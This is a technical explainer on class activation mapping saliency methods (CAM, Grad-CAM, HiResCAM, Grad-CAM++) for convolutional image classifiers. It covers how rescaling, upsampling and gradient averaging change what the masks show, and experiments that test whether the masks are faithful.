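# Saliency masks built from convolutional feature channels, and how rescaling changes what they show

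## How feature channels become a mask over an image

A saliency mask is a picture laid over a photograph to show which regions mattered to an image classifier's output. Most viewers assume that bright regions counted towards the class in question and dark ones did not. One large family of methods builds these masks from numbers that the classifier already computes to reach its answer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced the first of these methods, class activation mapping (CAM), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, and most later methods in the family have CAM in their names. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review by Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), covers 57 papers that generate, refine or analyse maps of this kind. Researchers have since extended the idea to transformers and to models that match images with text, but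 the arithmetic is easiest to follow in the convolutional classifiers where it began.

People use masks to locate objects and to explain what a network used, and the literature does not always distinguish these purposes. Localisation is how well a mask covers the object a person would mark. Faithfulness is how closely the mask reflects what the network used. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful mask highlights the water and localises the boat badly.

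### The classifier

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers. In each convolutional layer, small filters slide over the layer's input, and each filter measures how strongly a learned pattern occurs at every place. The resulting grid of numbers from one filter is called a channel, and each cell in it is called a position. Most networks set negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU, for rectified linear unit), so the channels that explanation methods use usually contain no negative values.

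Deeper layers have smaller grids and more channels. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, turns a 224×224-pixel image into 2,048 channels, each a 7×7 grid. Each position in the grid corresponds to a 32×32-pixel patch of the image.

The head is everything between the chosen layer and the output. If the chosen layer is the last convolutional one in ResNet-50, the head is short. Global average pooling replaces each channel with the mean of its 49 values, and a linear layer then gives each class a weighted sum of the 2,048 means plus a constant, the bias. VGG, an older design, has a longer head, with three layers and non-linear steps between them.

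For each class the head puts out a class score (also called a logit), and the softmax function turns the scores into class probabilities between 0 and 1:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Two classes with scores of 0.5 and −0.5 get probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, and so do two classes with scores of 10.5 and 9.5. A class score therefore has no natural zero, and a class's probability can rise just because another class's score has fallen. The designer of an explanation method has to choose whether to explain the score or the probability, and the choice affects the channel weights.

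### The common recipe

Eshghi and colleagues give the general form as a weighted sum of channels followed by a function that usually removes negative values. Spelled out in full, with the steps that the formula omits, the procedure runs like this:

1. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last, and run the image through the network to obtain its channels.
2. Give every channel a single number, its channel weight, for the class under explanation.
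3. Multiply each channel by its weight and add up the results position by position. The sum is the raw map. It holds negative values wherever channels with negative weights outweigh the others.
4. Set the negative values to zero. Some methods skip this.
5. Rescale the map, that is, bring its values into the range from 0 to 1. Papers often call this normalisation, a word that also names an unrelated operation inside networks.
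6. Upsample the map, enlarging the coarse grid to the size of the image. The result is the mask.
7. Colour the mask and lay it over the photograph, or multiply the photograph by it.

Most of the field's innovation is in step 2. *TextCAM* (2025), which translates channel weights into verbal descriptions, notes that many methods after CAM keep its linear combination and differ only in how they obtain the weights. Papers usually describe steps 4 to 6 in a sentence or less, although these steps produce the picture readers see.

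The order of the steps also varies. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) presents a method for radar images that upsamples before taking the weighted sum, then removes negatives and rescales at the end. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) applies a slight blur after the sum and before the enlargement. A small example further on shows why both choices change the mask.

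### Where the weights are the network's own

The original CAM takes its weights from a trained linear layer. Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers at the end of well-known classifiers of the time with one new convolutional layer, global average pooling and a single linear layer. They then trained the altered networks further on the 1.3 million labelled photographs of the ImageNet challenge. The changes usually lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. AlexNet, the oldest of the networks, lost more, so they added two convolutional layers to compensate.

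With such a head the derivation takes two lines. Let $A_k(i,j)$ be the value of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, let $N$ be the number of positions, and let $w_k^c$ be the weight by which the linear layer multiplies the mean of channel $k$ for class $c$. The class score is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j) \right)$$

where $b_c$ is the bias. Both sums are finite, so their order does not matter:

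$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A_k(i,j)}_{M_c(i,j)}$$

The quantity over the brace is the raw map $M_c$. For every image, the class score is exactly the average of $M_c$ plus the bias. Zhou and colleagues use sums where the formula above uses averages, but this changes the map by at most a constant factor, which rescaling cancels. They also set the bias to zero and report that this has little or no effect on classification.

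$M_c(i,j)/N$ is therefore the contribution of position $(i,j)$ to the class score. The score is the sum of these contributions plus the bias, so a negative contribution lowers it. Few other methods in the family have these properties.

Jae Myung Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) note in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* that one can swap the pooling and the linear layer, so that the network applies the class weights at each position first and averages afterwards. The scores stay the same, but the ordinary forward computation now produces the raw maps of all 1,000 ImageNet classes as a 1000×7×7 block of numbers. In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) describe the extra memory this requires as negligible. Each raw map is then an intermediate result from which the network computes its answer, rather than an explanation added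 afterwards.

The decomposition is exact only if the head is linear. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023) describes this as an architectural constraint that requires global average pooling and one fully connected layer. If the head contains a ReLU, the effect of one position on the score can depend on the values at other positions, so there may be no fixed set of channel weights that reproduces the score for every image. Grad-CAM, the best-known successor, uses averaged gradients in place of these weights. Even with a linear head, the decomposition applies to the class score and not to the softmax probability, which also depends on the scores of all other classes.

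The algebra starts from the channels and doesn't cover how the network computed each channel's 49 values from the pixels. The mask spreads each position's value over a 32×32 patch of the image, but in a deep network the area that can influence that value, its receptive field, is usually far larger. Mucsányi and colleagues call the step from position to patch "a huge leap of trust". The step has some support because convolution treats all places alike, so when an object moves across the image, the active positions move with it. As a counterexample, they cite DeepLab, a segmentation network whose filters sample spaced-out pixels, so its receptive fields resemble a checkerboard. CAM applied to DeepLab also shows a checkerboard, even if the object sits in one place, so the link between position and patch visibly fails there. In ordinary classifiers the link holds well enough for the maps to do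 decently in tests of soundness, though nothing guarantees it.

The original paper tested localisation. Zhou and colleagues kept the area of each map above 20% of its highest value and drew a box around the largest connected piece. On the ImageNet test set, their best network made errors in 42.9% of images when allowed five guesses, and in 37.1% with a hand-made rule for choosing the boxes. AlexNet, trained on human-drawn boxes, had an error rate of 34.2%, and GoogLeNet with such training had 26.7%. Their network's results are impressive given that it was trained without boxes, and they show that the maps tend to be high where objects are. The maps also change with the class. For one photograph, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part of a building and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part. These tests do not measure faithfulness. The case for CAM's faithfulness rests on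 the algebra above, which covers only the raw map.

### What rescaling does to four numbers

A toy network shows what happens to the raw map afterwards. Its last convolutional layer has two channels of 2×2 positions. Written row by row, channel 1 is [[4,0],[0,0]] and channel 2 is [[0,2],[2,0]]. For the class of interest, the linear layer gives channel 1 a weight of 1 and channel 2 a weight of −0.5, with zero bias, so the pattern of channel 1 raises the class score and that of channel 2 lowers it.

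At the top left, the raw map is 1×4 − 0.5×0 = 4. At the top right and bottom left it is −0.5×2 = −1, and at the bottom right, where neither channel is active, it is 0. The raw map is [[4,−1],[−1,0]], and its average is 0.5. The network gets the same value by averaging each channel before applying the weights. Both channels have a mean of 1, so the result is 1×1 − 0.5×1 = 0.5.

Two ways of rescaling dominate in practice. Max rescaling sets negative values to zero and divides by the largest value. Min-max rescaling subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range:

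$$\text{max: } \frac{\max(0, M)}{M_{\max}} \qquad\qquad \text{min-max: } \frac{M - M_{\min}}{M_{\max} - M_{\min}}$$

Jae Myung Kim and colleagues trace max rescaling to the CAM paper and min-max rescaling to the Grad-CAM paper. In the example, max rescaling divides each value by 4, while min-max rescaling adds 1 and then divides by 5.

| Position | Raw map | Contribution to the score | After max rescaling | After min-max rescaling |
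|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | −1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | −1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Max rescaling turns the map into [[1,0],[0,0]]. This hides the evidence against the class, because the two positions that lowered the score now look the same as the one that had no effect on it. Min-max rescaling gives [[1,0],[0,0.2]], which keeps the order of the values but shifts zero to 0.2. The bottom-right position, which had no effect, now looks like mild support for the class, and the two positions that counted against the class seem to have had no effect. The maps' means are 0.25 and 0.3, so neither still averages to the class score of 0.5.

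If the second weight is −2 instead of −0.5, the raw map becomes [[4,−4],[−4,0]] and the class score drops from 0.5 to −1. Max rescaling still gives [[1,0],[0,0]], so a viewer would see no change. Min-max rescaling shows a change, but in the wrong place, raising the value at the empty position from 0.2 to 0.5. The same would happen in any map whose minimum fell that far.

Real maps behave the same way. In *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Jeesoo Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) compared rescaling methods on maps from several classifiers. They report that the minimum of a raw map is negative in most cases, and that exceptionally low minimums are not rare. When the minimum is that low, min-max rescaling raises the whole background so much that almost the entire image is treated as the object, which affects localisation scores. The cause may be a single spot of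 very low values, far from anything of interest in the image.

Jeesoo Kim and colleagues give a milder version of max rescaling, which divides by the largest value without removing negatives. This turns the example into [[1,−0.25],[−0.25,0]], keeping both the zero and the signs. The difference hardly matters for drawing boxes, since the cut-off is normally above zero and negative values fall below it either way. It matters a good deal for an explanation, but only if the display has a colour for negative values, which the usual displays lack.

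The formulas also handle some maps badly or not at all. If every value in a raw map is negative, so that each position counts against the class, max rescaling has no positive value to divide by. Min-max rescaling still assigns 1 to the least negative position, but it is then hard to say what a value such as 0.2 or 1 means.

### From 49 numbers to 50,176 pixels

A map of 7×7 positions has 49 values, and an image of 224×224 pixels has room for 50,176. Upsampling fills in the rest, at more than a thousand pixels per value. The crudest way, nearest-neighbour interpolation, copies each value across its patch and yields a mosaic of squares. The customary way is bilinear interpolation, which makes each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest positions. For a pixel that lies a fraction $u$ of the way across and a fraction $v$ of the way down between four neighbours $a$, $b$ (top row) and $c$,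 $d$ (bottom row), the value is

$$(1-u)(1-v)\,a + u(1-v)\,b + (1-u)v\,c + uv\,d$$

In the toy example after max rescaling, the values fall from 1 at the top-left position through 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 to 0 at the top-right. The layer itself has only a 4 in one cell and a −1 in the next. The formula produces every value in between, which looks like a gentle fade on screen. An object with a sharp edge and one with a blurred edge would get the same fade if they led to the same four numbers. When the edge of a mask seems to follow a dog's back, the viewer has little reason to trust detail finer than one position, which here is 32 pixels.

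*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) says that the usual method, which combines bilinear upsampling with a single weight per channel, smooths the map implicitly. Its proposed method gives each position in a channel its own weight and smooths explicitly with Gaussian upsampling, which lets more distant positions influence a pixel too. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* applies a blur with a standard deviation of 0.5 to make highly concentrated maps look more continuous. The paper points out that this blur doesn't change the channel weights. It does change the values at individual positions, because an empty cell next to a strong one gains some brightness from its neighbour, so the added smoothness comes from the filter.

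Mucsányi and colleagues state that enlarging the map has no theoretical justification and that the choice between nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic interpolation changes the attributions. The order of the steps also changes them. Halfway between the top-left 4 and the top-right −1, the raw map interpolates to 1.5, so enlarging first and then applying max rescaling gives 1.5/4 = 0.375. Rescaling first turns the 4 into 1 and the −1 into 0, which gives 0.5 at the same point. The highlighted area ends four fifths of the way across if the map is enlarged first, but extends all the way if it is rescaled first. Min-max rescaling gives the same result in either order as long as the enlarged grid still contains the extreme values, because subtracting a constant and dividing by another has the same effect before or after taking a weighted average. The radar method enlarges the channels before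 adding them up, which would make no difference by itself, but it also removes negatives after the interpolation, and that does affect the result.

The last step colours the mask, often from blue for 0 to red for 1, and blends it with the photograph. With max rescaling, blue covers both the parts of the image that provided evidence against the class and the parts that were irrelevant. With min-max rescaling, deep blue marks the strongest evidence against the class, and a lighter blue may mark no evidence at all. Viewers cannot tell which meaning applies unless the caption names the rescaling.

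A mask gains real detail only when the grid has more positions. Zhou and colleagues removed late layers from GoogLeNet, which enlarged its final grid from 7×7 to 14×14 positions. Localisation error with five guesses fell from 49.3% to 43.0% on the validation images, while classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. They attribute the original network's poorer localisation to its coarse grid. The altered network also had an additional convolutional layer and further training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grid size, but the larger grid does contain four times as many measured values.

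Other methods try to add the detail afterwards. According to *F-CAM* (2021), common networks shrink the image by a factor of up to 32, and plain interpolation ignores colour and texture, so the mask's boundaries do not match the object's. *F-CAM* trains a decoder to produce a full-resolution map, using foreground and background pixels sampled from the coarse map, together with assumptions about image statistics and object size. *FeatUp* (2024) argues that coarse maps cannot resolve small objects, and uses a trained upsampler to enlarge the features from 14×14 to 224×224 before computing the map. Masks from these methods can have crisp outlines, but *F-CAM*'s outlines depend partly on the photograph's colours and on assumptions about object size. A good fit to the object is therefore evidence of localisation, but only weak evidence of what the classifier used.

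## Channel weights from gradients in Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

CAM works only on networks with a linear head. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) removed this restriction by computing the channel weights from gradients, which exist for any differentiable head. Their method needs no new training and also works on networks that write captions or answer questions about images. It is still in regular use. For instance, in *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to align its Grad-CAM maps with masks from a second network.

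### From gradients to channel weights

The gradient of a class score with respect to one value in a channel is the rate at which the score changes when that value alone changes slightly. If the gradient is 3, raising the value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. A single backward pass through the head yields the gradients for every position of every channel. Grad-CAM averages them over the $N$ positions of each channel and uses the average as the channel weight:

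$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}$$

It then forms the weighted sum and sets negative values to zero:

$$L_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(i,j) \right)$$

Rescaling and bilinear upsampling turn the result into a mask.

Selvaraju and colleagues call the weight a partial linearisation of the head. The gradients approximate the head as linear near the current image, and averaging them keeps one slope per channel instead of one per position. Both simplifications are exact if the head consists of global average pooling and one linear layer. Raising a single value in channel $k$ by some amount raises the channel's mean by $1/N$ of that amount, and the linear layer multiplies the mean by $w_k^c$, so the gradient at every position, and therefore the average, is $w_k^c/N$. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's map is CAM's raw map divided by $N$,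 which is 49 in ResNet-50. Either form of rescaling cancels this constant, so the two methods produce the same mask if they treat negative values the same way.

The equality holds for the class score but not for the class probability. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, report that some implementations take the gradient after the softmax, and the formula that Hong and colleagues give does the same. The gradient is then

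$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)} = p_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)} - \sum_m p_m \frac{\partial S_m}{\partial A_k(i,j)} \right)$$

where $m$ runs over all classes. A channel that raises every class score equally gets a weight of zero, so the map shows what separates the class from its rivals. With only two classes, the gradient is $p_c(1-p_c)$ times the difference between the gradients of the two scores. At a probability of 0.9999 that factor is about 0.0001, and the raw map almost vanishes. Rescaling stretches it back to full brightness.

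### What the ReLU discards

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to keep only features with a positive influence on the class. They argue that negative positions probably belong to other categories in the image. They tested the step on the ImageNet validation set by drawing a box around the largest connected region above 15% of each map's highest value. With one guess per image, the localisation error was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it.

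Min-max rescaling would explain why the ReLU makes such a large difference to localisation. If rescaling left zero in place, a cut-off at 15% of the maximum would exclude negative values even without a ReLU. But when a map contains negative values, min-max rescaling raises zero, which can push positions above the cut-off even though they have no effect on the score. If the ReLU comes first, the smallest value is normally 0, so min-max rescaling gives the same mask as max rescaling. Part of the ReLU's benefit may therefore come from keeping zero in place. When every value in the map is positive, the ReLU does not prevent the shift, and min-max rescaling shows the weakest support as no support.

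The ReLU removes evidence against the class, which an explanation might need. Selvaraju and colleagues recover this evidence in a second map by negating the gradients before averaging them. This negates every channel weight, so the toy network's raw map [[4,−1],[−1,0]] becomes [[−4,1],[1,0]], and the ReLU leaves [[0,1],[1,0]]. They call the result a counterfactual explanation because removing what is in the highlighted regions should make the network more confident in the class.

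Together, the ordinary map and the reversed map contain everything in the raw map, but rescaling them separately loses their relative size. In the example, the strongest support is 4 and the strongest opposition is 1, yet max rescaling gives both maps a peak of 1. If the opposition grew fourfold, neither mask would change. Dividing both maps by the same number would preserve the comparison.

An experiment with VGG-16 shows the same loss on a photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered an image of a dog and a cat so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probabilities of "boxer" and "tiger cat" fell to about $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-16}$. Grad-CAM maps for these two classes still located the animals, which Selvaraju and colleagues count as robustness. This is a good result for localisation, but as explanations the masks do not show that the network gave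 both classes almost no probability.

The height of a map's peak can be informative. In another test, a map counted as a hit if its highest point fell on an object of the right class. Selvaraju and colleagues also let a method reject a class if the map's peak was below a threshold. This is only possible before rescaling, which sets every peak to 1. Grad-CAM was right in 70.58% of cases, compared with 60.30% for c-MWP, a competing method.

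### What averaging loses

Some heads have no global average pooling and give each position its own weight. Suppose a channel has the value 2 at both of its two positions, and the head multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 0. The class score is 3×2 + 0×2 = 6, and the positions contribute (6,0). The gradients are (3,0), which average 1.5, so Grad-CAM computes 1.5×(2,2) = (3,3). Max rescaling turns this into (1,1), so the mask shows both positions as equal even though the first produced the whole score. Min-max rescaling would divide zero by zero.

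Other values lead to different errors:

| Channel | Head's weights | True contributions | Grad-CAM | After max rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | (3,0) | (6,0) | (3,3) | (1,1) |
| (2,2) | (3,−1) | (6,−2) | (2,2) | (1,1) |
| (0,2) | (3,0) | (0,0) | (0,3) | (0,1) |

In the second row, the mask highlights a position that lowered the score. The ReLU cannot remove it, because the averaging has already made its value positive. In the third row, nothing contributed to the score, but the mask still has a bright spot.

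Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace such errors to the single weight per channel. This weight can strengthen or weaken a channel, or flip all its signs, but it cannot change the pattern inside the channel. For example, if a head has learned that a blue patch counts towards "airplane" only near the top of the picture, Grad-CAM would still treat a blue patch at the bottom the same way.

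Their remedy, HiResCAM (high-resolution class activation mapping), leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each gradient by the value at the same position and then adds up the channels:

$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)} \, A_k(i,j)$$

In the example this gives (3×2, 0×2) = (6,0), which max rescaling turns into (1,0). HiResCAM has no single weight per channel, so a channel can count for the class at one position and against it at another. The name is slightly misleading, because the map has no more positions than Grad-CAM's. A related method, LayerCAM, sets negative gradients to zero before the multiplication, according to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), which analyzes several of these methods using game theory. In the table's second row, LayerCAM would give (6,0) where HiResCAM gives (6,−2).

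In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) also criticised the averaging, but for favouring patterns that cover a large area. In their example, three channels are active at 15, 4 and 2 of 80 positions, with a gradient of 1 wherever they are active. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller objects or parts fade. Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients and multiplies each positive one by its own coefficient before adding them up, which is meant to even out such differences. However, Lerma and Lucas found that in VGG-16 the coefficients are nearly always close to ½. If the coefficient were constant, the three weights would keep their ratio of 15 to 4 to 2, and Grad-CAM++ would amount to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. Removing these gradients explains most of the visible difference between the two methods. A channel with gradients of 1 and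 −3 gets a weight of −1 from Grad-CAM and a positive one from Grad-CAM++, so it brightens the map instead of darkening it. Since no channel normally gets a negative weight in Grad-CAM++, nothing subtracts from the sum, and the maps tend to cover more of the image. Lerma and Lucas also multiplied 4,219 photographs by the masks and compared the resulting class probabilities. On a geometric average, the probability with Grad-CAM++ was 1.24 times that with Grad-CAM, but only 1.06 times that with Grad-CAM restricted to positive gradients.

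### HiResCAM's guarantee and its conditions

Draelos and Carin prove that, under three conditions, HiResCAM highlights exactly the positions that increase the class score. The channels must come from the last convolutional layer, a single fully connected layer must lead from them to the class scores, and the gradient must be that of the class score before any softmax or sigmoid. The result still holds if global average pooling comes before the fully connected layer, because that pooling is linear.

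The proof is short. Under these conditions, the class score is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_k^c(i,j) \, A_k(i,j)$$

where $w_k^c(i,j)$ is the weight that the layer gives to channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$. The gradient with respect to $A_k(i,j)$ is exactly this weight. Multiplying it by the value reproduces one term of the sum, and adding up the channels gives the contribution of the position. The class score is therefore the sum of all values in the HiResCAM map plus the bias. This is CAM's decomposition with a separate weight for each position.

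The guarantee applies to each position's net contribution, so if one channel adds 5 at a position and another subtracts 5, the map shows 0 there. As with CAM, the sum holds only for the raw map on the coarse grid, before the ReLU and rescaling.

Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for either method when the head has several fully connected layers. The ReLUs between the layers cause the difficulty. The HiResCAM values still add up to the class score minus an offset, but the offset now depends on which ReLUs are active, and so on the image. The offset can therefore include evidence from the image. Suppose a head computes $1 - \max(0, 1-a)$ from a single channel value $a$. At $a=2$ the score is 1, and at $a=0$ it would be 0, so the value affects the score. But the score is flat around $a=2$, so the gradient is zero and both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM leave the position dark. This effect is called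 gradient saturation, and Eshghi and colleagues list it among Grad-CAM's limitations.

The opposite error also occurs. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) showed that maps for a VGG-like network were positive in a part of the image that the network could not use. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with a general guarantee for arbitrary networks. For sensitive uses, they recommended CAM on a network built for it, or HiResCAM on a network with one fully connected layer.

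### What the experiments measured

To compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin needed networks on which the two methods give different maps. They took a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, replaced the usual ending with a single fully connected layer without global average pooling, and trained both on 7,087 photographs of 20 kinds of object from the standard PASCAL VOC 2012 collection and an extension of it. For the 1,449 validation images, they measured how far each map was from the locations the network had used. HiResCAM's distance was always 0, while Grad-CAM's mean distance for each kind of object ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes on the ResNet, and from 0.70 to 2.80 on the DenseNet.

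That zero follows from the proof, since on these networks the locations used are by definition the HiResCAM map. Grad-CAM's numbers are more informative because they show that the error occurs in trained networks as well as in constructed examples. They don't show much about the error's form, because the measure (the square root of the summed squared differences) can't distinguish one large error from many small ones.

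Grad-CAM did slightly better than HiResCAM at covering objects. Draelos and Carin turned each map into an outline, using the best cut-off for each method, network and class, and measured its overlap with the true outline as a percentage of the total area the two covered. Grad-CAM averaged 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1% on the ResNet, compared with 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet. Grad-CAM's lead was largest for classes such as sofas and people, while HiResCAM was ahead for airplanes and birds on the DenseNet. Draelos and Carin argue against ever using such scores to decide which explanation is correct, since a faithful map can localise badly.

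They also showed 250 pairs of ResNet maps to online workers, without saying which method had produced each map, and collected 3,750 answers from 42 people. More workers chose Grad-CAM's highlights than HiResCAM's as bigger in 16 of the 20 classes, as smoother or rounder in all 20, and as more focused on the object in 18. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger and 14% the HiResCAM one. Potted plants were an exception, with 22% and 68%. The workers could judge how well a highlight fitted an object but not what the network had used, so their preference for Grad-CAM on focus is compatible with its maps reflecting the network's computation less closely.

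The drawback of that preference is clearest in medical images. Draelos and Carin applied both methods to a network trained on chest CT scans. In the examples they show, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for two lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM masks might mistakenly conclude that the network had relied on the wrong organ. These are selected examples, though, and don't show how often the two methods disagree in this way.

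The human studies in the Grad-CAM paper tested Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM mask by the output of guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation carries a modified gradient back to the pixels and gives a detailed picture that hardly changes from class to class. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 workers visualisations for photographs with two kinds of object and asked which of the two each visualisation depicted. The workers were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. If they had only the two categories to choose from, guessing would have been right about half the time, so 61.23% is a modest result despite the large improvement.

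In a second study, 54 workers compared visualisations from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 for images that both classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. On average, they favoured VGG-16 with both methods, rating it 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. This is weaker support for Grad-CAM itself than it may seem. Draelos and Carin cite earlier work in which guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM still produced convincing pictures after researchers randomised the network's parameters, although Grad-CAM on its own passed that test.

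Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked 13 people with no background in the field to choose between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM for 250 images. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points and Grad-CAM 56.08, with 84.23 for "same". The participants had to pick the map that best described the object, so this too was a test of localisation, although the researchers interpret the result as greater trust in the network.

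In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness without relying on human judgement. They covered patches of 2,510 PASCAL images, recorded how much the network's score changed, and correlated the ranking of the patches by this change with their ranking by map intensity. The correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM scored highest, but a correlation of about 0.25 leaves most of the ranking unexplained.

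### The case for Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM's larger and smoother highlights help locate objects. Classifiers often rely on a small, distinctive part of an object, so researchers who derive object outlines from such maps try to spread the highlights over the rest of it. Draelos and Carin accept Grad-CAM for this purpose.

Grad-CAM also leaves the network unchanged. On ImageNet, the version of VGG-16 rebuilt for CAM misclassified 33.40% of images, compared with 30.38% for the original. The two methods had similar localisation errors. With one guess, Grad-CAM's error was 56.51% and CAM's was 57.20%; with five guesses, Grad-CAM's was 46.41% and CAM's was 45.14%.

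Coarse maps can reveal a serious fault. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps suggested that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the training set and retrained the model, accuracy rose to 90%. No guarantee exists for VGG-16's type of head, but the retraining provided a check on what the maps suggested.

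The strongest argument for Grad-CAM is that it matches HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer of many common networks. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet among the designs that end in global average pooling and one fully connected layer. At that last convolutional layer, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical explanations of the class score in these networks, so the guarantee covers all three. At earlier layers, the gradients vary from position to position and the methods diverge.

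Grad-CAM and HiResCAM also agree on some networks that the guarantee does not cover. If a head begins with global average pooling, everything after it receives only the channel means, so the gradient is the same at every position of a channel however many layers follow, and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) used a network of this type in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* to classify images made from malicious programs. It consisted of MobileNetV2 followed by global average pooling, a 256-unit ReLU layer and an output layer. The maps from the two methods differed negligibly, as the algebra predicts. This agreement does not indicate that either method is faithful, because the ReLU layer after the pooling can still saturate, and both methods would then miss the same evidence.

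## Heatmaps of a network that cannot see part of the image

With most trained networks, nobody knows exactly which parts of an image the network used, so nobody can check a heatmap against the truth. To avoid this problem, Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a network that cannot use the bottom of its input, so anything a heatmap highlights there is an error.

### A wall between the channels and the head

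Their network is a variant of VGG16 without the last pooling step, so its convolutional layers end in 256 channels of 14×14 positions. Three fully connected layers follow. The first has a separate weight for every position of every channel, and the researchers fixed the weights for the bottom 9 of the 14 rows at zero throughout training. As a result, only values in the top 5 rows can affect the class scores.

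Those 9 rows make up 64% of the grid, but the unseen part of the image is much smaller. The fifth row's patches end at pixel row 80, while its receptive field extends to pixel row 170, because every convolution also uses neighbouring values. Only the lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows, 24% of the image, cannot affect the output.

The masked network classified 66.5% of the ImageNet validation images correctly with one guess and 87.0% with five, compared with 71.5% and 90.4% for the same network without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the small loss to ImageNet photographs having centred subjects, which leaves enough information in the upper part of the image. The masked network is therefore a reasonable classifier, and its heatmaps should be no more unusual than those of an ordinary VGG.

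The researchers made two test sets of 100 images. Each image shows two animals of the same class, one above the other. In STACK-MIX, the top 170 pixel rows come from one ImageNet photograph and the bottom 54 from another. These images have a visible seam, so the researchers made a second set, STACK-GEN, with the image generator DALL·E 3. They prompted it for photographs of one animal stacked on another of its kind, then cropped the results so that one animal lay mostly in the unseen zone.

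The test is demanding because both animals belong to the same class. The filters slide over the whole image and the wall comes after them, so the lower animal activates much the same channels as the upper one. A method can tell the two apart only if it accounts for how the head uses each position.

### How much of each map fell in the unseen zone

For an upsampled map $\Lambda$, Taimeskhanov and colleagues computed

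$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{171:224} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

The score is the norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ of the unseen pixel rows divided by that of the whole map, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared values. A uniform map would score √(54/224), or about 0.49. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
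| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |
| *Uniform map* | *49* | *49* |

Every method except HiResCAM highlighted the unseen zone to some extent. Because the measure squares the values, a score of 22.7 means about 5% of the map's summed squares lie in that zone. The zone's root-mean-square brightness is then a little under half that of the whole map. EigenCAM did worse than a uniform map. It derives its weights from the channels alone, without using the head, so the wall cannot affect them.

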